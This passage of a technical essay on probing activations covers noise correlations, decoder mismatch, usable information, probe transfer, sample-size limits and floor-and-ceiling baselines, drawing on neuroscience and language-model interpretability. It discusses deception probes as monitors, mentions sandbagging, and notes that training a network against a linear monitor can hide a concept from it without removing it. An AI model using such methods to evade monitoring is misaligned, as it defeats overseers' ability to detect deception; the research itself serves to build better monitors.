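| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
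| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 2.78 | 1 |

In the first row, correlation doubles the information, and a probe that ignores the correlation still gets the full benefit. In the third row, correlation leaves the information unchanged, but a probe that ignores the correlation loses 39% of it. That probe does worse than the first unit alone, which has a d′² of 1. Adding units can therefore make a mismatched probe worse, although it never hurts the best probe.

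Ignoring noise correlations does no harm at all when they are differential correlations, which are shared noise along the signal direction Δμ. Adding εΔμΔμᵀ to the noise covariance Σ changes the length of Σ⁻¹Δμ but not its direction. A probe built without any knowledge of this noise therefore still has the best possible weights, although the noise may have destroyed most of the information.

### When brains could ignore correlations

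Wu, Nakahara and colleagues, in *Population Decoding Based on an Unfaithful Model*, analysed a decoder that knows each neuron's tuning curve but treats the noise as independent. Wu, Nakahara and Amari (2001) returned to the problem in *Population Coding with Correlation and an Unfaithful Model*. The conference paper considers a large population with evenly spaced, symmetric tuning curves, in which every pair of neurons has the same noise correlation c. At any stimulus, about as many neurons increase their firing as decrease it when the stimulus changes slightly, so noise that moves them all together is perpendicular to the signal. The decoder's error variance is then

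(1 − c)σ² / Σᵢ fᵢ′²,

where σ² is each neuron's noise variance and fᵢ′ is the slope of its tuning curve. A decoder that knows the correlations has exactly the same error. With c = 0.5, the error variance is half of what it would be with independent noise, as in the first row of the table.

Wu and colleagues also simulated correlations that weaken with the distance between the neurons' preferred stimuli. The simplified decoder did about as well as the full one and needed a fifth of the computing time. They caution that these results may not hold for other tuning curves and correlations.

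Some recordings look like this favourable case. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Network Anisotropy Trumps Noise for Efficient Object Coding*, recorded about 80 neurons at once in the inferior temporal cortex of anaesthetised macaques, an area that supports object recognition. Noise correlations were stronger between neurons with similar tuning, and they reduced the population's capacity to encode objects. Yet decoders that took the correlations into account did no better than those that ignored them. The second row of the table shows the same pattern, in which the correlations reduce the information present but ignoring them causes no further loss.

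In the retina, by contrast, a decoder that ignores correlations between cells can extract much less information. Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, recorded rat ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain. They fitted one model in which neighbouring cells influence each other and one in which they do not, then inverted each to decode the brightness of a point in the image. The model with correlations extracted 22% more information in bright light and 105% more in dim light, where the correlations were stronger.

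In dim light, the decoder that assumed independence usually did worse with a whole group of cells than with the central cell alone, as in the third row of the table. On average, this happened in 83% of resampled comparisons. In the affected groups, the central cell provided 75% more information than the group.

Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018), in *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, found a milder loss in two motion areas of the marmoset brain. They trained one set of linear decoders on real recordings and another on recordings shuffled to remove the correlations between neurons, then tested both on real recordings. The decoders trained on real recordings generally did better.

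The recordings do not support a general rule about whether a probe can ignore the covariance. A researcher with labelled activations can fit one probe that uses the covariance and one that ignores it, then compare them on held-out inputs from the same source.

### Measuring the loss in bits

The squared separation determines accuracy only if the scores are Gaussian. In the early 2000s, Sheila Nirenberg, Peter Latham and colleagues developed a measure of the loss for any kind of noise. Their ΔI is the average value of

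log [ p(C | x) / q(C | x) ],

where p(C | x) is the true probability of the correct concept value given the activity x, and q(C | x) is the probability from a decoder that treats the noise as independent. ΔI is thus the extra log loss from ignoring correlations.

ΔI can greatly overstate how much information a decoder loses by ignoring correlations. Suppose a signal about a true-or-false concept is right 80% of the time and ten units all copy it. The signal provides 0.28 bits of information. A decoder that treats the copies as independent evidence raises odds of 4 to 1 to the tenth power, which gives about a million to one. Its answers are still right 80% of the time, so someone who uses only the answers loses nothing. But each wrong answer adds about 20 bits of log loss, which makes ΔI equal to 3.3 bits, about twelve times the information the signal provides. *Disambiguating the Role of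 Noise Correlations When Decoding Neural Populations Together* (Eyherabide, 2016) notes that for this reason many researchers treat ΔI as only an upper bound.

Latham and Nirenberg's revised measure of 2005 first corrects the decoder's confidence. It raises every likelihood q(x | c) to the same power β and chooses the β that minimises the loss. In the example, β = 1/10 turns a million to one back into 4 to 1, and the loss is zero. The information that remains is

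I\* = max over β of the average of log [ q(x | C)^β / Σ_c p(c) q(x | c)^β ].

Neri Merhav and colleagues derived I\* in 1994 for communication channels whose receiver has a wrong model of the noise. *Adaptive neural information processing with dynamical electrical synapses* applies it to pairs of neurons, to separate the information in their firing rates from the information in their correlations. For a probe, I\* is the reduction in log loss after the best rescaling of its log-odds, which machine learning researchers call temperature scaling.

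Even I\* can overestimate the information lost. Eyherabide shows that the loss computed from I\* can exceed the loss measured from the decoder's actual answers. It can also grow, by up to about 100% of the transmitted information, when two populations that carry unrelated information are decoded together instead of separately. This can happen because the formula uses a single β for both populations, and no value fits both if one consists of ten copies of the same unit and the other of truly independent units.

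For a probe that raises alarms, the loss in accuracy at the chosen threshold matters more than either measure. I\* is more useful when people act on the probe's probabilities and can recalibrate them.

### A concept that no direction separates

A better noise model cannot help a linear probe if the concept leaves the average activations unchanged. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle based on such a case in 2026. The puzzle's small classifier detects eight properties of a short text, including whether it mentions food or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. One solver trained probes on the 64 activations of the second hidden layer and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For countries, the linear probe had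 an AUC of 0.49, about the 0.5 expected by chance, while a small neural network reached 0.99.

The layer represents food and countries along nearly the same direction. Texts that mention food have positive values along this direction, and other texts have negative ones. Texts that mention a country have values close to zero, and other texts have values further from zero on either side. The squared value predicted whether a text mentioned a country with an AUC of 0.976. Food and countries were independent in the data, so a correlation between them does not explain this result.

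In an idealised version, texts with a country have the value −1 or 1 and other texts have −2 or 2, all equally often. Δμ is zero, as it was for the earlier unit that was either 0 or ±3. One threshold would still classify 75% of the cases correctly, and squaring the value would separate the two groups completely. Logistic regression can't learn that threshold because any nonzero weight on the axis increases its average log loss.

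Training a network against a probe can also produce such codes. The solver trained another version of the classifier against a linear adversary that tried to read the country property from two dedicated activations. The texts with countries split into two clusters, with the other texts between them. The linear AUC was 0.52, but a small neural network still reached 0.97, and the classifier's accuracy on countries was 95%. Training a language model against a linear monitor could similarly make a concept unreadable to the monitor without removing it from the model.

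### Usable information

The country property illustrates why Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a family of permitted decoders. Linear decoders can extract almost no information about countries from the puzzle's second hidden layer, but decoders that can square a weighted sum can extract a great deal. The later hidden layers create linearly usable information. Linear decoders can read the property from the last hidden layer because the classifier's own output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, passed through a logistic function.

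Several familiar measures are special cases of usable information. If the decoders are linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the variable, up to the choice of units. The d/m limit on the variance that linear readouts can explain under superposition is therefore a limit on usable information. I\* is also, in effect, a special case, in which the family of decoders contains one mismatched decoder at every level of confidence.

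### Simple, expressive or shaped like the network

The definition of usable information does not settle which family of probes to use, and researchers disagree about it. Those who favour simple probes worry that a flexible probe may compute something that the network has not computed. Imagine a network that reads two numbers from an image and calculates their product. A neural network probe on an early layer that represents only the two numbers could learn to multiply them and predict the product accurately, even though the network had not yet calculated it. A linear probe cannot multiply, so it would probably succeed only after the network had calculated the product.

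However, a simple probe can fail just because the researcher's labels differ from the network's. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The first researchers to study it needed nonlinear probes to read whether a piece was black or white. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A black piece is "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so when the data include both players' turns, the resulting shifts in the activations largely cancel and leave little or no signal direction for colour. The nonlinear probes could recover colour by combining ownership with whose turn it was.

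The argument for expressive probes is that restricting the decoder can only lower the estimate of how much information is present. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained the best probes they could. Someone monitoring a model for deception has a similar reason to prefer expressive probes, since a correct alarm is equally useful whether the network or the probe did the last step of the calculation. An auditor with only linear probes would have concluded that the puzzle's second hidden layer contained no information about countries. However, expressive probes need more data. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in an estimate of usable information grows with the complexity of the probe family.

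A third position, the architectural bottleneck principle, is that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the layer. In the puzzle, that component calculates weighted sums and sets negative results to zero. With s as the value on the food axis, two such units give

ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(−s − 1),

which is 0 when s is −1 or 1, and 1 when s is −2 or 2. The next layer could therefore separate texts with and without a country in a single step. A linear probe is weaker than this layer, while a deep neural network may be much stronger.

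A probe with the same form as the component that reads the activations estimates what that component could extract, but the probe may learn weights that the component does not have. Choosing that form is harder in transformers because many later components read the same residual stream, including attention heads at other tokens.

A simple probe is better for supporting claims about how a network represents a concept, and an expressive probe for claims that a concept is absent. Training both takes little compute, and a large gap between their scores, as in the puzzle, is informative.

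### Fixed weights on changed inputs

A probe can suit its training data in every respect and fail elsewhere. If the signal direction and noise covariance on new inputs are Δμ′ and Σ′, a probe with fixed weights w separates the two concept values by

wᵀΔμ′ / √(wᵀΣ′w)

standard deviations. The separation shrinks if the new inputs add noise that the weights pick up, or if the concept shifts the activations in a different direction. It becomes negative if w and Δμ′ are more than 90° apart, and the probe then does worse than chance.

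When Δμ = (1, 0) and the two units have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, the best probe subtracts 0.8 times the second unit from the first. If the units are uncorrelated on new inputs, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. The variance of the score rises from 0.36 to 1.64, and accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. The mean-difference probe uses only the first unit and stays at 69%. The subtraction improves on the mean-difference probe only if the correlation on new inputs is above 0.4, half its value in the training data.

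A change in the signal can do more damage. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.8, but true statements on a new topic also raise the second unit by 1.5. The corrected probe then scores true statements lower than false ones on average, and its accuracy is 43%. A probe fitted to the new topic would reach 78%, so the layer still holds plenty of information.

Accuracy can also fall when the weights remain ideal. If d′ = 3 and a new topic raises the scores of true and false statements alike by 1.5 standard deviations, half of the false statements cross the threshold. Accuracy drops from 93% to 75%, but a transfer test that reports only AUC cannot detect the drop, because the ranking within the topic does not change and the AUC stays at 98%.

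Changes in the noise do not always harm decoding. Chaplin and colleagues showed marmosets moving dots and weakened the motion by replacing some of the dots with random ones. Correlations between the neurons increased as the motion weakened, but one set of decoder weights worked at every strength without a significant loss of performance.

### Mean-difference and covariance-corrected truth probes

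In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used both kinds of probe on LLaMA-2 activations for simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country. They used Σ⁻¹Δμ when testing a probe on held-out statements from the same dataset, and Δμ alone when testing it on a different dataset.

Their reason was that truth may share a layer with other features whose directions overlap with its own. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from such a feature to reduce interference, even if the feature varies independently of truth. This helps as long as the feature keeps varying in the same way, but it moves the weights away from the direction that represents truth. On datasets the probes had not seen, mean-difference probes were on average about as accurate as logistic regression for the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and less accurate for the one with 7 billion.

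Neither probe can separate truth from a property that accompanies it throughout the training data, because that property becomes part of Δμ. In the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. In negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation was −0.63. Training on both sets weakens the contribution of such properties, and the resulting probes generalised better. Probes trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, because the sign of wᵀΔμ′ had reversed.

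The mean-difference direction had a clearer advantage when Marks and Tegmark used it to change the model's activations. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, then measured how far the model moved towards labelling these statements as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. With directions learned from the city statements, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

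The result fits the earlier distinction between a signal direction and a weight vector, which may include components that only cancel noise. Researchers who want to alter a concept therefore have good reason to use Δμ, even where Σ⁻¹Δμ decodes the concept more accurately.

Later work on deception probes suggests limiting the directions a probe can use as a compromise. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three deception datasets not in the training data. They split the training activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. Probes restricted to a small subset of these components did nearly as well on the new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

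To find suitable components without training on the new data, the researchers had a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. On a dataset of insider trading reports, probes on the highest-scoring components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and one trained on the test data. They closed only 25% of the gap on a dataset about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The directions that the original probe weighted heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the training data. Keeping the components with the highest variance instead can discard most of the signal.

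### How different the new inputs are

A transfer test is less informative when its datasets are similar. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for deception in the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After training on one subject, such as geography, the probe separated lies from honest answers on other subjects with an AUC of 1.0. But the prompts for every subject used the same template to produce deception, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would train the probe on one format of deception and evaluate it on another.

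*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared a single deception probe with probes for particular types of deception. The best universal probe improved AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The choice of instructions for producing the honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

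Brains may face the same trade-off. Ni, Huang and colleagues hypothesise that observers use one set of neuronal weights for all stimuli instead of the best set for each (*A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, 2022). This could explain why perception often improves when noise correlations fall, even though this should make little difference to an optimal decoder.

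The larger gain in Natarajan and colleagues' comparison comes from choosing the probes in hindsight. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that an operator could achieve that gain, but only if they knew in advance which type of deception to expect.

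## Reading a probe score against limited data, floors and ceilings

A probe for a typical language-model layer has thousands of weights, which a researcher has to estimate from labelled examples. When labels are scarce, the probe scores higher on its training data than on new data, and its score on new data is lower than the best probe for that layer could achieve. Even an accurately measured score may reveal little about the model if the label can be predicted from the wording of the inputs alone.

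### Perfect fits to meaningless labels

Suppose a researcher labels the four corners of a square true or false at random. A straight line separates the true corners from the false ones in 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The exceptions are the two in which opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners don't.

Thomas Cover published a general version of this count in 1965. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it for n points in d dimensions, with no special alignments among the points and a boundary through the origin. The number of labellings that such a boundary can separate is

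2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Dividing by 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings, gives the probability that a linear probe can fit random labels perfectly. This probability is 1 for up to d points and exactly ½ for 2d points. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives a related result: if randomly labelled points arrive one at a time, the average number that a linear boundary can separate before it first fails is 2d.

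For a layer with d = 4,096 dimensions, 2d is 8,192 points. The chance that a probe can fit random labels perfectly drops sharply around this number, from 98% with 8,000 points to about 1% with 8,400.

Real activations may lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which makes random labels harder to fit. Even so, linear classifiers often fit real labels perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested small training sets from six text datasets at each of 28 layers, and a linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. Perfect training accuracy on such a set is therefore very weak evidence that the layer represents the concept.

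### Why held-out scores fall short

Accuracy on held-out examples avoids this problem, but it underestimates what the layer allows. The best weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ, and a probe has to use estimates of both Σ and Δμ. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, calculated the cost for Gaussian noise. If n training examples are split equally between the two concept values and γ = d/n is below 1, the accuracy approaches

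Φ( d′² √(1 − γ) / (2 √(d′² + 4γ)) )

as n and d grow together. The term 4γ comes from errors in the estimated means, and the factor √(1 − γ) comes from errors in the estimated covariance. With unlimited data, γ is zero and the formula reduces to Φ(d′/2).

If d′ = 3, the best possible accuracy is 93%. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a probe trained on 8,192 examples (γ = ½) reaches only 83%. Most of this loss comes from errors in the estimated covariance, since a probe given the true Σ, with only the means left to estimate, would reach 91%. Some linear boundary would almost certainly fit all 8,192 training labels, so the same data can give a training accuracy of 100% and a held-out accuracy of 83% when the layer's limit is 93%.

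The table compares this probe with a mean-difference probe, which doesn't estimate the covariance. The comparison assumes the noise is equally strong in every direction, so ignoring the covariance does no harm.

| Training examples | Probe with estimated covariance | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 71% | 90% |
| 8,192 | 83% | 91% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 93% |

A probe can also miss many true cases when a concept is rare. Suppose the training set has 20,000 false cases but only 1,000 true ones, and the probe puts its threshold halfway between the estimated means. By Wang and Jiang's formula for classes of unequal size, the probe classifies 94% of new false cases correctly but only 74% of true ones. The estimated mean of the smaller class has larger random errors, which shift the threshold towards that class. Wang and Jiang derive a correction to the constant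 b that removes the shift. In this example, it makes both accuracies 87%.

### Why regularisation helps

Sampling error spreads out the variances in an estimated covariance matrix. Even if the true noise variance is 1 in every direction, a sample of 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions has a variance of about 0.09 in some directions and about 2.9 in others. The inverse of this matrix amplifies the signal in the lowest-variance direction 34 times as much as in the highest-variance one, although the difference is entirely due to chance.

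Ridge regularisation adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting the estimated covariance matrix. With λ = 1, the ratio of 34 falls to 3.6. Wang and Jiang's formula for this case gives an accuracy of 90%, compared with 83% without regularisation. Regularisation also works with fewer examples than dimensions, where the unregularised matrix has no inverse. With 2,048 examples and λ = 1, the accuracy is still 84%.

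As λ grows, the weights approach those of the mean-difference probe. That is ideal here, but it would lower accuracy where a probe has to use correlations to cancel noise. Researchers therefore usually try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on a second set of examples, outside the training set. They need a third set for the final score, because the chosen λ may have done well on the second set partly by luck.

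A probe can score well even when its weights are inaccurate. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) proves an "inaccuracy principle" for ridge regression, which says that no correlation structure makes it easy both to predict well and to estimate the true weights. This is another reason not to treat a probe's weight vector as the direction that represents a concept.

### Estimating the limit directly

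A researcher who wants to know how much linear information a layer holds could insert the estimated means and covariance into d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ. The result is too high, because random errors in the means add to the squared signal and inverting the estimated covariance exaggerates it further. Kanitscheider and colleagues derived a correction for linear Fisher information. For a concept with two values and T examples of each, it amounts to

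corrected d′² = naive d′² × (2T − d − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2d/T.

With 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 examples of each value, the naive estimate averages about 22 when the true d′² is 9, which would imply an accuracy of 99%. For a concept that has no effect on the activations, it averages about 4, which would imply 84%. The corrected estimate is right on average in both cases if the noise is Gaussian, and Kanitscheider and colleagues found that it is robust to realistic departures from this assumption.

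In a simulation of 50 neurons, a cross-validated decoder needed about 25 times as many trials per stimulus as neurons to recover 90% of the true information. With 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate was typically within 11% of the true value and the decoder within 24%. The decoder needed 1,000 trials per stimulus to match the corrected estimate. But the correction requires more than about d/2 examples of each concept value, and just above that number its estimates vary so much that the decoder can be more accurate.

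In *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, Smith and Parker (2021) applied the corrected formula to recordings from monkeys judging depth. Their sessions averaged between 10 and 33 units, depending on the brain area, and about 110 trials at each of 13 depths. To match the lowest of these ratios of trials to units, a layer with 4,096 units would need about 14,500 labelled examples of each concept value.

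The corrected estimate describes the best linear readout, but there may not be enough data to build that readout. Someone operating a monitor needs the held-out score of the actual probe. The corrected estimate is more useful for comparing layers or measuring redundancy.

### Control tasks

Researchers who probed language models for grammar also worried that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this for part-of-speech probes by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "ran" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

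On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network had almost the same accuracy on real parts of speech, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Reducing the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and left its accuracy on real parts of speech at 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

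Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be slightly ahead on accuracy because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

Researchers still use their method, with controls adapted to particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of about 0.26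 on a Qwen model and 0.28 on a Llama model, so they had learned more than position.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both how accurate a probe becomes and how hard it is to reach that accuracy. A hypothetical sender and receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label takes 0.15 bits to send if the probe gives it probability 0.9, and 6.6 bits if the probe gives it probability 0.01. After each block, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, until the receiver has every label.

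The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the task from few examples. On ELMo's first layer, a neural network probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random tags. The real tags took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000. On the fixed word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because a random tag depends only on the word. The real tags still needed fewer bits, 173,000 against 302,000. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. Across ten probe designs, the description lengths were also more stable than the accuracies.

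Neither method settles what a good score means. Control tasks rely on the assumption that activations contain no information about the random labels, but each word always gets the same label, so the label can be recovered from any layer that preserves the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that uses a language model's own prompting mechanism. The probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

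Both methods can also give a good result when the input makes the concept obvious. If every true statement in a dataset contains the word "indeed", a probe will learn the labels quickly and fail to learn random ones, so it will have high selectivity and a short description length. A simple word counter would do just as well without the language model.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026; not the Garg of the earlier theorems on superposition) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom.

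Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, O the simple inputs and I the full input. For scores measured by R², the share of variance explained, the definitions are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T),

where E[Var(T | O)] is the average uncertainty about T that remains once O is known. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

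(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

No probe on a deterministic network can exceed the ceiling, whatever its form, because of the data-processing inequality. A probe can fall below the floor, which makes its normalised score negative. This happens if the layer has lost some of the simple inputs or the probe can't extract them.

The same raw score can mean very different things. Garg used scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, to predict a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was measured. In one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, but measurement depth alone gave a floor of 0.60. In another the R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. The probe recovered a similar share of the range between floor and ceiling in both, 57% and 52%.

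### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Suppose that T depends on the simple inputs O and a hidden variable Z, and that the rest of the input provides evidence about Z. This evidence can change the best prediction of T, and the headroom is the variance of that change divided by the variance of T. Garg proves that the headroom can vanish for two reasons.

If T hardly depends on Z, knowing Z adds little, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. More precisely, if changing Z by one unit never changes T by more than L, the headroom is at most L² times the average variance of Z given O, divided by the variance of T.

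If the evidence contains little information about Z, the ceiling is close to the floor, so a perfect representation can't score much above the floor. This can happen even when T depends heavily on Z, and Garg calls it weak identification. If Z can change T by at most M, the headroom between floor and ceiling is at most M² times the mutual information between the evidence and Z given O, divided by twice the variance of T.

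### A falling score without a worse representation

Garg tested the framework on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an estimate of the same effect and the variance σᵢ² of its sampling error. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network isn't given. The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how much the estimates differ. The probe predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple inputs were the reported variances, and the full input added the estimates. Because the data came from a known statistical model, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly, by numerical integration.

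The researcher then changed the inputs so that sampling error typically made up 71% of each study's variance instead of 31%. The table gives the results for the largest network.

| | Original inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

R² fell mainly because τ² was weakly identified. Noisier estimates contain less information about τ², which lowered the ceiling, and the lower ceiling accounts for most of the fall. The probe recovered about the same share of the ceiling as before, as the small rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is within the variation between training runs. A damaged representation was therefore not the main cause, even though the network's prediction error rose twelvefold.

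An older method, conditional probing, measures how much a probe improves when it gets the activations as well as the simple inputs. With linear probes, this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which by itself would also suggest a worse representation. Dividing each gain by the headroom gives 0.95 in both cases.

The normalised score does not show that the network handled the new inputs well. The network's error was 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator given τ², compared with 1.03 times before. Some of this gap is unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer, but the network may also have made poor use of information that the probe could still decode.

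### Four published probing studies

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models. For place names, the simple inputs were counts of short strings of letters. For statements and conversations, they also included counts of words and word pairs. A classifier or regression trained on these counts, without any language model, gave the floor. The true ceilings were unknown, so Garg set them to 1.

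Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes on Llama-2 could read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from their names. Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount of this information, since names contain clues such as a region's language or a state's name.

| Dataset | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B / 70B model | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
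| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The probes for world and US places score clearly higher than spelling can explain. For New York City, the smaller model's score is below the floor, and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error. Borough names and street numbers could account for both scores, so neither score is evidence of a map of the city.

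In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Garg's floor for Othello-GPT came from predicting the board using a record of who had placed each disc and when, ignoring all flips. This predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The ceiling here is 1, since the moves determine the board. A linear probe reached 74%, a normalised score of −0.30, while a nonlinear probe reached 89% and recovered 45% of the headroom. With the relative labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor was 81%, and a linear probe reached 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom. This is strong evidence that the activations include the effect of flips, in a form that a linear probe can read only with the relative labels.

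In most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, a statement's wording predicted its truth at chance or only slightly better. The exceptions were the two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where wording set floors of 99% and 97%. A statement that begins with a very large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true, so a high probe score within these two datasets shows little about the model.

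Transfer between datasets is better evidence. When trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, a text classifier was at chance (49%), while the published probes for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models both reached 97%. When the training data was statements about cities and their negations and the test data was negated translations, the floor was 50% and the probes reached 96% and 99%.

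Other transfers were much less successful. A text classifier trained only on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cue it had learned reverses. The smaller model's probe scored 7%, behaving almost exactly like a classifier that had learned the wording, while the larger model's probe scored 55%. Garg doesn't calculate a normalised score where the floor is well below chance, since such a floor only means that a cue has reversed.

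**User attributes.** Yida Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat could identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the conversations reached 92% to 98%, and each probe's score was within the classifier's margin of error. The users were language models playing roles, with instructions to display these attributes. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on those of another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues were specific to the first model's style.

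These results do not rule out an internal model of the user. A floor of 98% leaves almost no room to detect one, and a difference of one or two points between probe and floor changes the normalised score greatly. A better test would use conversations that reveal the attribute less plainly.

### The choice of reference points

A normalised score depends on which simple inputs define the floor. In Othello, the linear probe for black and white recovers 33% of the headroom when the floor uses only a square's position and the move number. Adding the most recent moves to the floor reduces this to 24%, and adding the full record of who placed each disc gives the −30% above. Each floor corresponds to a different question about what the network has computed. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe scores and, where no single choice is natural, reporting several floors of increasing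 strength.

An ideal decoder with knowledge of geography could locate Lisbon from the letters of its name alone. Garg's floor for text is instead the score that a decoder can achieve by learning from the probe's own training examples. The headroom above this floor therefore includes both facts the model memorised during its training and anything it computes from the input. The floor would probably rise with more training examples or a better text classifier.

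Setting an unknown ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive normalised score, while a floor that is too low raises it, and these errors need not cancel. Estimating the ceiling with a weak decoder makes it too low. In the experiment with simulated studies, a linear decoder put the original ceiling at 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe then recovered 95% of the headroom. That figure compares the activations with what a linear decoder could get from a prepared summary of the input, not with everything the input contains.

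### Label errors and ambiguous concepts

Wrong labels also limit the score a probe can reach. If a random 5% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong, a perfect probe scores 95%. A probe that is right 93% of the time scores 88.7%, since it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. The effect on R² is larger. For a concept with two equally common values, the same errors lower the highest possible R² from 1 to 0.81.

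Random label errors need not distort the normalised score if the ceiling accounts for them. With the floor at chance, the probe in this example recovers 86% of the headroom on clean labels. On noisy labels it still recovers 86% if the ceiling is set to 95%, but appears to recover only 77% if the ceiling is set to 100%.

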